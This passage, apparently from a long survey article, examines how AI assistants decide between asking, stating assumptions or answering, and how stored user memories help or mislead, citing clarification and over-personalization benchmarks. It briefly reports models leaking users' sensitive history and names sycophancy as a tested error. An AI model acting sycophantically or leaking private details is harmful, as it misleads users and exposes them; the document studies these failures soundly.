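|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.89 |
| New York | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Tokyo | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.270, and 0.240 / 0.270 is 0.89. The last column is P(meaning | profile). For now, we assume that the user's words are equally likely under all three readings, so they don't change the probabilities.

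The memory reverses the order of the two leading readings because it is twelve times as common among people who mean San Francisco. In this framework, a memory is irrelevant to a request if it leaves the probabilities of the readings unchanged. A memory that the user likes hiking would presumably be about equally common in all three groups, so it would be irrelevant here.

Next come the costs, in arbitrary units. A silent answer about the wrong team costs 10, because the user may not notice the mistake. A clarifying question costs 2. Stating an assumption costs 0.5 for the extra sentence, plus 4 if the assumption is wrong and the user has to correct it. If p is the probability of the best reading, the expected costs are:

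- answer silently: 10(1 − p)
- state the assumption: 0.5 + 4(1 − p)
- ask: 2, if the reply settles the matter

The assistant should ask when p is below 0.625, state its assumption when p is between 0.625 and about 0.917, and answer without stating the assumption when p is higher. At each threshold, the two adjacent options are equally good.

Without the memory, the most likely reading is New York, with a probability of 0.50, so the assistant should ask. The memory raises the probability of San Francisco to 0.89, so the assistant should give the San Francisco roster and state that it assumed that city. The expected loss falls from 2 to 0.94, so by this measure the memory is worth 1.06 units to the user.

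The user's wording can shift the probabilities further. Suppose that someone with this profile would write just "giants" 90% of the time when they mean San Francisco, but only 30% of the time when they mean one of the other teams. Updating on these likelihoods raises the probability of San Francisco from 0.89 to 0.96, and answering without stating the assumption becomes the best choice.

Unlike Horvitz's LookOut, a chat assistant can't simply do nothing when the probability is low, because the user is waiting for a reply.

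### What a question is worth

Another way to put the rule is that a question is worth asking when the answer can be expected to save more than the question costs. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as:

V(a | h) = E[max E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's reply, y is the assistant's result, and U(y) is its usefulness to the user. E is an expected value, and the outer E averages over the possible replies. Each "max" picks the best result available. The formula compares the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply with the best it can expect now. With the San Francisco memory, the best way to answer now has an expected loss of 0.94. Even a perfect reply could not reduce the loss by more than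 that, so a question that carries a penalty of 2 is not worth asking.

The same reasoning also applies outside chat assistants. *CATWAY* (2026) uses it to decide when a robot should ask about an instruction. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models how people choose between acting and asking in terms of expected regret, which is roughly how much worse off they would be if they acted without knowing.

A clarifying question is less useful if the user can easily correct a wrong answer. Most earlier work ignored this because it assumed that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that takes corrections into account. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the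 user's replies to possible questions and, if users can respond to an answer, their corrections. It asks only if asking is still the better choice after accounting for the effort involved.

In a test of household tasks that depended on personal preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask about them satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did around 6% better than a policy of always asking. In a separate question-answering test where the simulated user could correct answers afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. General-purpose reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

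### Two changes to the example

Suppose several people share the account, and the probability that the memory describes the person typing is only 0.4. If it does, the probability of San Francisco is 0.89. If it doesn't, the probability returns to 0.40. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 0.60, which is just below the lower threshold, so asking is slightly better, at 2.00 compared with 2.12.

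Or suppose the account has one user, who wants the assistant to buy non-refundable tickets for "the next Giants game". A mistake now means a loss of 100, and stating which team it assumed after the purchase adds 0.5 without reducing that loss. The assistant should ask unless 100(1 − p) is less than 2, the loss from asking, that is, unless p exceeds 0.98.

| Situation | p | Answer silently | State the assumption | Ask |
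|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | **2.00** |
| San Francisco memory | 0.89 | 1.11 | **0.94** | 2.00 |
| Memory, plus the user's habits of wording | 0.96 | **0.40** | 0.66 | 2.00 |
| Memory on a shared account | 0.60 | 4.04 | 2.12 | **2.00** |
| Memory, irreversible mistake | 0.89 | 11.11 | 11.61 | **2.00** |

The second and last rows use the same memory and the same probability. That evidence is strong enough for printing a roster but far too weak for spending the user's money, so whether a profile should settle a request can't depend on the profile alone.

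### Where the calculation breaks down

The thresholds assume that the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that readings it puts at 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If it reports 0.95 but is right only 55% of the time, it will answer without stating an assumption, at an expected loss of 4.5, when asking would have meant a loss of 2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the probabilities a language model assigns to text often shift with typos or length, regardless of meaning, so they ask the model for a verbal score instead. That avoids one source of error, but verbal scores may not be calibrated either.

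Bayes' rule also assigns no probability to a reading that is not on the list. Sydney has a Giants team that plays Australian rules football, and Belfast has one that plays ice hockey. The figure of 0.89 holds only if the user means one of the three listed teams, so a fan in Belfast would get San Francisco's roster or, at best, a choice of three wrong teams. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that no system can list everything a user might want, so theirs works with a small set of guesses. An open question such as "Which Giants?" can bring up a missing reading that a question with fixed options may not.

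Penalties vary between people, and small changes in them matter. If the user is driving and the penalty for a question is 4 instead of 2, asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.125. With three readings, the most likely one always has a probability of at least a third, so the assistant would never ask this driver which one they meant.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adjust to such differences. The model can give one answer, give several or ask a question. In one example, the user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model is given two penalties, α for each question it asks and β for each word in its answer. Its reward is accuracy (from 0 to 100) − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer).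 Asking is worthwhile if it is expected to raise accuracy by more than α points.

Telling a model the penalties for questions and words was not enough to make it respond appropriately. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about 24% of the time when questions carried no penalty, 34% when the penalty was 2 points and 50% when it was 20, though it should have asked less as the penalty rose. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less, dropping from 34% to 22%, but it listed several answers more than half the time even when every word carried a high penalty. Google has since released newer models. After training, the much smaller Gemma 2 9B asked less as the penalty rose, including at penalties it had not seen before. Its average reward on ambiguous questions was 6.6, compared with 1.3 when it always answered directly. Berant and colleagues set the penalties themselves, and they suggest that future assistants could infer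 them from a user's behavior. The assistant would then have to infer the user's patience as well, and could get it wrong.

Finally, a clarifying question can itself reveal information from a profile. Asking "Do you mean the San Francisco team, since you used to take your daughter to their games?" reveals something about the account holder's family to whoever is at the keyboard, while asking "Which Giants?" does not. The calculation assigns both questions the same penalty of 2. A stated assumption can also reveal profile information if it includes the reason. But if the assistant leaves the reason out, the user can correct the team without learning that the memory behind the assumption is wrong.

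### Training a model to ask useful questions

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which introduces a test of clarification over several turns, notes that a model that decides to ask must also find a helpful question, use the reply and stop at the right time. Pranav M R and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of finding a helpful question with a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. The second question is probably better if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, even though it sounds pedantic.

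To train a model to tell such questions apart, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details and hid between 1 and 15 of them. Important details were more likely to be hidden. A language model rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request. The assistant, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

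In a test on 78 new descriptions, each assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When they could ask no questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions and not its guesses.

The training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions. When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they generally asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number was fixed. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help either, even in tests with impatient users.

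The team then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, described it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, before the system generated an image. With the trained assistant, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. Their descriptions and images also moved closer to the originals. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, descriptions improved by 0.035 (versus 0.018 with the untrained assistant) and images by 0.016 (versus 0.009). However, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and its conversations had more words (267 versus 195).

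Both assistants in this study asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study shows that better questions help but provides little evidence about whether an assistant can judge when to ask. The participants could also look at the right answer, a photograph, throughout, whereas someone who wants a Valentine's card may not have decided whether it should be funny.

### Giving several readings at once

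An assistant can answer more than one reading of a request instead of asking or guessing. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to produce up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. One request in their data is "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. They rewarded the model for the share of valid answers it covered when a request was ambiguous, and for leaving out unnecessary alternatives when it was clear.

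The trained model found every valid answer for 61% of the ambiguous questions about a text passage, compared with 46% for the same model given instructions but no training. On database requests like the one about films, the figures were 74% and 4%. People who checked a sample judged that about nine in ten interpretations fitted their accompanying answers.

The trained model was weak on clear questions about passages, where only 41% of its answers were correct, the same as before training. This was largely because it kept adding unnecessary alternatives. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That argument is less convincing when the assistant reads its answer aloud to someone who is driving.

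They also compared their model with one trained to ask clarifying questions about the passages. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones, scoring 83.0 against 75.1 on a scale of similarity in meaning. But the two systems used different base models, and the score does not count the effort it takes the user to pick the right answer from a list. The score also leaves out an advantage of lists for users who worry about overreach, since the assistant doesn't need to know anything about them.

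### Looking in memory before asking

Neither of these systems had access to a user profile. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) trained G-STEER, a model based on Qwen3-8B that does. It rewrites a user's request before passing it to a deep research agent. At each step it can search the user's stored memories, ask the user a question, or stop and write the new request. It was first trained on example conversations in which some questions became relevant only after the user had answered an earlier one. It was then trained on simulated users, with a reward that rose with the number of important user-specific points it covered and fell with every question and memory search. A question reduced the reward more than a search did, because it places a greater burden on the user.

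On 45 test requests, G-STEER asked 4.09 questions and made 1.2 memory searches on average. The strongest rival, which could not search memory, asked 12.04 questions. Weighted by importance, G-STEER covered 42.5% of the relevant points and the rival 40.6%, so G-STEER's main advantage was asking fewer questions. When Yoon and Lee let the untrained model choose between searching memory and asking the user, it never searched memory.

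The effect on the research could be large. One user wanted a plan for building a personal brand on social media. Given the original request, a research agent looked up advice for YouTube and Instagram creators. G-STEER's version specified that the user mainly made picture carousels for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and wanted to avoid medical advice, so the agent searched for that platform's image formats and its rules on health content. An automated judge also rated two research agents' reports as better suited to the user when they worked from G-STEER's versions, with scores of 4.35 and 5.70, up from 3.70 and 5.05 for the original requests. The rival's scores were only slightly lower, at 4.25 and 5.53.

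The reward penalizes a memory search less than a question. A search takes less of the user's time, but a user who answers a question knows what they have disclosed and is usually right about themselves. A memory may be out of date, or the user may not want it used for this purpose, and the search penalty doesn't account for either risk. The coverage score doesn't detect such mistakes, because it checks whether the new request addresses a point such as the user's preferred platform, not whether the evidence supports the value given. Yoon and Lee designed their system to leave weak inferences and unnecessarily sensitive details out of the memories it stores. But the users were simulated, so the study couldn't show whether real people would object to how their memories were used.

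### How often research agents ask

These systems all had special training. Wen and colleagues measured what research agents do without it. They took the questions from which they had removed scope, terminology and preferences, and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels, which agreed almost perfectly with human judgement on a sample of about 192 responses. The table gives the results for questions missing all three kinds of information.

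| Question set | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
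| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions with any regularity, and it did so in fewer than one in five cases. The two agents built specifically for research almost never asked, which may partly reflect their design, since the public version of DR Tulu can't continue a conversation after its report. The agents' instructions also didn't include a warning that a question might be incomplete.

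An agent that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome, because many omissions do no harm. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, DR Tulu's answer still earned a perfect score. They also edited a question about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to omit that the bleeding followed a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu then wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Only this second omission called for a clarifying question, though both edits removed just a few words of medical context.

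In three of four comparisons, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than those in which the agent missed the gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to fail, while the gaps they miss are often mild enough to fill correctly. A simpler reason not to expect much from stated assumptions in this test is that the judge scored each report as delivered, with no user to correct it. In the Giants example, a wrong stated assumption does less harm than a silent mistake because the user reads it and objects.

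## How much a profile improves answers to ambiguous requests

The measured benefit of a profile depends on what researchers compare it with. An assistant without a profile can still guess the most common meaning or ask the user, so a profile that improves on a poor generic answer may add nothing to a good guess. Shopping searches are useful for measuring this benefit because they are very short and leave out a few well-defined details.

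### Working out what shoppers mean

Aiyappa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IntentTune*, studied searches such as "boots" and "watch", which don't specify whom the item is for. The team, which works at eBay, tried to infer the missing age group and gender from three kinds of evidence:

- overall demand, meaning the product category that best fits the search across all shoppers;
- profile attributes, here the broad age group and gender that users gave when they opened their accounts;
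- the user's own searches from a one-month period.

A language model made the inference from the profile attributes or the past searches. To test it, the team paired each of 30 ambiguous searches with each of 30 active users, and annotators labelled what the user would probably have meant by the search. They could choose "unspecified" if the evidence was inconclusive. The last row of the table gives the score for choosing the most common label for all 900 pairs.

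| Evidence | Named an age group | Age accuracy | Named a gender | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall demand | 77.3% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 38.7% |
| Profile attributes | 73.4% | 65.0% | 86.4% | 38.7% |
| Past searches | 90.2% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Most common label | – | 84.7% ("adult") | – | 40.2% ("unspecified") |

Past searches were far more accurate than profile attributes such as age and gender, probably because they are evidence of what a person shops for. For example, a man may mostly buy shoes for his daughter. If he searches for "boots", his recent searches for girls' shoes would suggest that he means girls' boots, while his age and gender would wrongly suggest men's boots.

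Profile attributes gave better coverage than past searches, letting the system name a gender in 86.4% of cases rather than 75.4%. An account can list a gender even if its owner hasn't searched for clothes all month. But the annotators thought only 59.8% of cases had a gender to name, so the system must have been wrong in at least 26.6% of all cases. The extra coverage came largely from cases where the system shouldn't have named a gender.

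Size was harder, and Aiyappa and colleagues tested only one source for it, past searches, which gave an acceptable answer 74.3% of the time. However, the annotators used the label "unspecified" 707 times. If each of those labels belonged to a different case, a system that never named a size would have scored about 79%.

The comparison also favours past searches, because the annotators consulted the same searches when choosing the correct labels. They also saw the account details and any filters the user had selected, but nobody asked the shoppers what they had wanted. The sample included only active users, so it doesn't cover new customers, who have no past searches.

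### When a generic guess is good enough

For age, always guessing "adult" would have been right in 85% of the cases, so even a perfect profile could have improved accuracy by only about 15 percentage points. Predictions based on past searches were slightly less accurate than that guess. For gender, no label covered more than 40% of the cases, which left room for a gain of almost 60 points, and predictions based on past searches gained 34.

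Research on web search described this pattern well before chat assistants became common. In a 2010 article, *Potential for Personalization*, Jaime Teevan, Susan Dumais and Eric Horvitz reported that people often disagreed about which results of the same search were relevant. The title refers to the gap between how well a search engine could do by tailoring results to each person and how well it does with one list for everybody. In 2008, Teevan, Dumais and Daniel Liebling had found that this gap varies greatly from one search to another. When everyone who types the same words wants the same page, personal information can't improve the results, though it can still make them worse.

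The same limit applies to an assistant. A profile can help a lot with "Who's on the roster of the giants?" because different people mean different teams. If nearly all users meant the San Francisco team, the assistant could answer about that team without using the profile.

### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. The first measure uses prompts that require a fact about the user, and the second includes cases such as a vegetarian asking for meal ideas. The third uses prompts whose right answer changes over time. OpenAI applied these measures to the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory.

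| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reported seven of these nine scores. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Aesop Academy (2026), and the 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026). These outlets are less established, but their figures match The Decoder's wherever they report the same scores.

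ChatGPT's newer memory does much better than older versions on every measure, but these comparisons don't show how much better ChatGPT answers with memory than without it. For that, OpenAI offers only examples, such as the question about the underwater photography setup.

In that example, knowing the equipment exposed a second ambiguity. ChatGPT found that probably no single trigger would give automatic exposure with both kinds of flash the user owned. It recommended the trigger for one of them because the user takes close-up photographs, and it explained the choice. The answer was good, but the example compares it with one from a version without memory that never asked which camera, housing and flash the user had. A reply to that question would have supplied most of the same facts.

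The most important omission from OpenAI's tests is requests where the assistant should not use a memory. In the examples OpenAI describes, the stored information is always relevant, or would be if it were up to date. A system that mentioned the user's diet in every conversation could therefore do very well on the vegetarian test. OpenAI does count instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences ChatGPT should follow, but by then the user has already had to object. Tests that score how well an assistant follows preferences also need to score how often it brings up preferences irrelevant to the request.

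### Preferences that models recall but don't use

A low score on OpenAI's second measure could mean that ChatGPT lost the preference or that it had the preference but didn't use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separated these failures by testing each preference twice. They gave 16 systems the chat histories of 50 invented users, who had 1,000 preferences in total. For a user with a pollen allergy, they asked directly whether the user had any seasonal allergies and, in a separate session, asked for a location and packing list for a spring picnic.

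GPT-5 judged the second answer against one that the same model had written without any history. The second answer passed if the preference had visibly influenced it in a way missing from the other. Unlike OpenAI's scores, this compares answers written with and without a profile.

The researchers also varied how the user had revealed each preference. In one version, the user stated the allergy outright. In another, they mentioned sneezing in an email they wanted the assistant to polish. In a third, they described watery eyes on windy days near blossoms and asked for tablets that wouldn't make them sleepy. The table gives the results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the whole history in its input. "Used" is the share of recalled preferences that also influenced the second answer.

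| How the user revealed it | Neutral preferences recalled | Used | Health preferences recalled | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it | 99.6% | 77.7% | 98.8% | 87.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 56.4% | 38.6% | 21.6% | 57.1% |
| Implied it | 84.0% | 55.1% | 72.2% | 69.2% |

Remarks made in passing were the hardest to recall, even harder than preferences the user had only implied. In the third version the whole conversation is about the symptoms, while in the email the sneezing is a detail in a request about something else. This is a problem for assistants because people often reveal things about themselves while asking for help with another task.

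Even the best systems used no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled, averaged over the three versions. Feng and colleagues emphasize that health preferences fared worst, which is true on average across the systems but not for the strongest models. In every version, Claude used a larger share of the health preferences it recalled than of the neutral ones.

The form of the history also matters. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, used 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, a memory product that extracts short facts from conversations, it used 54.6%.

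To find out why Mem0 still failed, the researchers examined 722 cases in which it had recalled a preference but not used it. Adding the original conversation to the input fixed 31% of them, so in those cases the system had probably failed to retrieve the right material. In another 53%, the model succeeded only when the researchers stated the preference in plain words. In the remaining 16%, it did not use the preference even then.

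Stating a preference plainly therefore helps, but a pass may not mean the answer improved. In one test, a user who enjoys virtual-reality games asks how to spend $600 on a gaming setup for a small flat. An answer that steers the budget towards a headset passes, even though the user may already own one or may want a better chair. The judge checked whether the preference had influenced the answer, but nobody checked whether the user would have preferred the result.

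### Testing use and restraint together

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested whether an assistant uses a profile and whether it can refrain from using it. They built 200 simulated users from more than a million records of social media activity. The records came from a dataset made by pooling about ten similar people at a time and drawing new histories from each pool, so no history belongs to a real individual. GPT-5.5 then added personalities, posts, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars. Each history covers 30 days, and the average length is about 400,000 tokens.

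The best of eight configurations, Claude Opus 4.8 searching through the files, scored 53.7% overall. All eight had access to the user's history in some form, so that score can't tell us what a profile adds. The more useful comparison is between ways of supplying the same history to the same model. These are some of the scores for GPT-5.5, as percentages:

| Task | Full history | Written summary | Facts retrieved by Mem0 | Searching the files |
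|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalizing an answer | 47 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Keeping up with changed preferences | 73 | 80 | 57 | 68 |
| Finding a vaguely remembered item | 49 | 6 | 26 | 56 |
| Leaving the profile out of a general question | 85 | 78 | 75 | 85 |

GPT-5.5 personalized its answers better with the written summary, which took up about 5,000 tokens per query, than with the full history, which took up 417,000. Its score rose 11 points on personalization but fell 7 points on leaving personal details out of answers to general questions. An evaluation that tested only personalization would not have detected the loss.

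Gemini 3.5 Flash did not have this trade-off. It did better on both tasks with a summary than with the full history, improving from 45% to 53% for personalizing and from 75% to 78% for restraint. When the history included a sensitive event such as a bereavement or divorce, its answers leaked private information in 36.6% of tests with the full history and 6.5% with a summary. A memory design that makes one model more careful can evidently make another less careful, so developers would have to test each combination of model and memory design.

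### What the gains depend on

A profile is most useful when its evidence is recent, and interests can change quickly. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests over the 30 days. Users kept returning to 77% of them, but 13% faded and 8% were new. After a short-term interest such as planning a cruise had expired, GPT-5.5 still relied on it in 51.4% of tests with Mem0 and 25.7% with a written summary. Mem0 could retrieve a fact on the right subject without confirming that it still applied.

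Specific evidence also works better than general impressions. The summary that worked so well for personalizing answers was almost useless for finding a particular post or message, because summarizing had removed those details. On a ranking score with a maximum of 100%, the systems reached 73% to 78% when following a user's instruction to show more or less of a topic, but 6% to 24% when recommending posts that suited a hidden motive they had to infer. The two tasks differ in other ways, but a gap that wide is a good reason to prefer what users have asked for over a guess about why they want it.

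The evidence should also come from the same kind of task, as in *IntentTune*, which used past searches as evidence for new ones. It is harder to say whether such evidence can replace a question, because none of these studies compares using a profile with asking the user one question. G-STEER, which could both search memories and ask questions, comes closest, but its coverage score doesn't separate the effects of the two.

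The gender results in *IntentTune* imply that roughly 66% to 79% of the genders the system named from past searches were correct. It named a gender in 679 of the 900 cases and gave the correct label, including "unspecified", in 667. It answered "unspecified" in the other 221 cases, so at least 446 of the genders it named were right. At most 538 were right, because only that many cases had a gender to name. The same reasoning gives a range of 29% to 45% for profile attributes.

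Under the invented penalties in the Giants example, an assistant should ask when its best reading has a probability below 62.5%, answer and state its assumption between 62.5% and about 91.7%, and answer without stating it above that. The assistant should therefore show women's boots and state its assumption if it has the shopper's past searches, but ask if it has only profile attributes. This result depends heavily on how much trouble a question causes. Clicking "women's" or "men's" takes a shopper very little effort. If that halves the penalty for asking, from 2 to 1, stating an assumption is better than asking only above 87.5%, and the assistant should ask even when it has the past searches.

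## When a true memory is applied to the wrong request

A shopper's past searches are good evidence about their next search because the two tasks match. But assistants also apply true facts about a user to requests that call for something else. Feng and colleagues, who applied Bayes' rule to assistants with memory, give the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant recommends fast tracks because the user's profile lists a taste for music with a strong rhythm. Correcting the profile wouldn't help, because the user does like that music.

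### How an irrelevant memory reaches the answer

The mistake happens in three steps. First, the system searches the stored memories for the ones closest in topic to the request, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Sleep audio and rhythmic music are both things to listen to, so they match fairly well. Second, the system adds the memory to the model's input. Third, the model uses the memory in its answer, as if being in the input showed that it was relevant.

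Topic similarity is a poor guide to whether a memory is relevant to a request. When Feng and colleagues used it to sort memories into those an assistant should ignore, could use or must follow, it was right 36% of the time, barely better than random guessing.

The search also tends to return something even when nothing relevant is stored. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows the memory text that one system supplied when a user named Caroline asked for budgeting strategies "that anyone can adopt". The text described her hopes of adopting a child, perhaps because her request contained the word "adopt", along with her guitar playing and a friend's running. It ended with an instruction that the response must not violate any of the user's preferences, which gave the model a reason to fit its budgeting advice around these details.

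Some products add memories to a chat without first searching for relevant ones. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Willison (2025) reported that ChatGPT was adding a detailed summary of his past conversations to every new chat, so the model received notes on his fondness for pelicans even when he asked about databases.

Feng and colleagues examined the third step in a single case. A user wanted a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat, and their profile included a memory that they enjoyed a lively home full of people. Adding this memory sharply raised the probability of the model writing words such as "lively" and "reunion" from close to zero. Hu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that memories received more than twice as much per token as the user's question. This is consistent with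 memories influencing the answer, as in the cat example, but high attention doesn't prove that they did.

### Irrelevant, misattributed and stale memories

In January 2026, Google published a list of known errors in Personal Intelligence, the feature that connects Gemini to a user's email, photos and other data. Venkatachary gives examples of each error, and most fall into three groups.

| Kind of error | What the record shows | What Gemini may do |
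|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The user has a marathon coming up | Assume that a question about socks concerns only running socks |
| Irrelevant | The user loves coffee shops | Plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops |
| Misattributed | The user bought heavy metal concert tickets, as a present for a brother | Suggest similar concerts to the user |
| Stale | The user had a partner, but they have separated | Suggest an anniversary dinner |
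| Stale | The user bought a book, then returned it | Recommend the next book in the series |

Only the first group is over-personalization in the strict sense, and even there the socks are a borderline case. A coming marathon makes it more likely that the user wants running socks, but Gemini was wrong to treat this as certain. It could have recommended everyday socks and added a pair for the race. The user planning a trip to Australia might welcome a café or two, but they asked to see the country, and that request has no ambiguity that an interest in coffee could resolve.

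In the second group, the receipt correctly shows who paid for the music but not who likes it. Shared household accounts cause the same confusion on YouTube. The third group contains outdated facts. Google also lists plain misreadings, such as mistaking a mother for a grandmother. It doesn't say how often any of these errors occur.

The groups need different remedies. A relevance check might remove the coffee shops, but it would keep the former partner, because a partner is relevant to an anniversary dinner.

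### Recognizing that a memory is irrelevant

RPEval, which Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, measures whether models can identify which memories to leave out. GPT-4.1 expanded 20 handwritten scenarios into 100 and wrote about 800 short, everyday requests for them. It then wrote preferences for each request under three labels. An assistant should ignore a love of horror films when planning a family trip. It may consider a liking for spicy food when suggesting restaurants ("support"), and it must respect that a user is vegetarian ("dominate").

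Automatic checks reduced the collection to 8,255 pairs of requests and preferences. People then reviewed about 1,000 of these, leaving a test set of 953. In 691 of those, the preference should be ignored. If a reviewer disagreed with a label, the researchers showed them GPT-4.1's reasoning and kept the pair only if the reviewer then accepted the label. This may have biased the labels towards GPT-4.1's judgments, but reviewers disputed only about 8% of the pairs.

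The researchers first asked models to choose the right label. The last column shows how often models chose every label correctly when a request came with several preferences.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Several at once, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 6% |
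| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 2% |

All four models did far worse than people at recognizing when to ignore a preference. The smallest model, Qwen, scored lowest, so the table doesn't show a simple trend of more capable models being worse at this, as Feng and colleagues conclude. That trend appears only when the models write full answers. In those answers, Qwen ignored irrelevant preferences 46% of the time, while the three larger models did so 2% to 7% of the time.

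Those rates are very low partly because the instructions told the model it needed to refer to the user's profile. However, adding a note that some preferences might be inappropriate and could be ignored barely changed the results. All four models are now dated, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4.1 also rated the answers from 0 to 5 for five kinds of error, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The most common errors were confining the answer to the user's preference and adding unneeded material. In one case, a parent asked for fresh vegetable dishes for a child, and the assistant added chicken, beef and shrimp because the parent liked high-protein food. In another, a checklist for camping with a dog included a small vase for flowers because the owner enjoyed a well-laid table.

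Two other errors were impractical suggestions and needless repetition of the profile. The fifth, under-personalization, was rare. An example is recommending films over two hours long to someone who dislikes long films. The consequences of these errors range from a wasted line, as with the vase, to unsuitable plans. One parent who enjoyed challenging routes asked for a family drive and got an unpaved road and a hike along a wild stretch of the Great Wall.

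### Answers with and without memory

OP-Bench, also from January 2026, compares answers from the same model with and without a memory system. Hu and colleagues took long conversations involving 20 speakers from an existing dataset, treated one speaker in each as the user, and extracted a profile. Language models then wrote questions designed to provoke three kinds of error: irrelevance, repetition, and sycophancy (which belongs with steering).

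Some of the irrelevance questions have no connection to the profile, such as a keen cook asking about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others are bait that looks related, such as a software engineer asking for fun things to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew. The repetition questions cover different aspects of one of the user's interests, and the score falls as the answers become more alike.

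Annotators compared two answers to each question, one written with memory and one without. They kept the question only if the answer with memory seemed inappropriate by comparison, which reduced 10,000 candidates to 1,700. Because they selected questions that cause this problem, the scores don't measure how often over-personalization happens in ordinary use.

The team tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with up to five memory systems each. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with four of the systems, where 100 is best. The overall score also includes the sycophancy questions.

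| | No memory | Plain search | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Variety of answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

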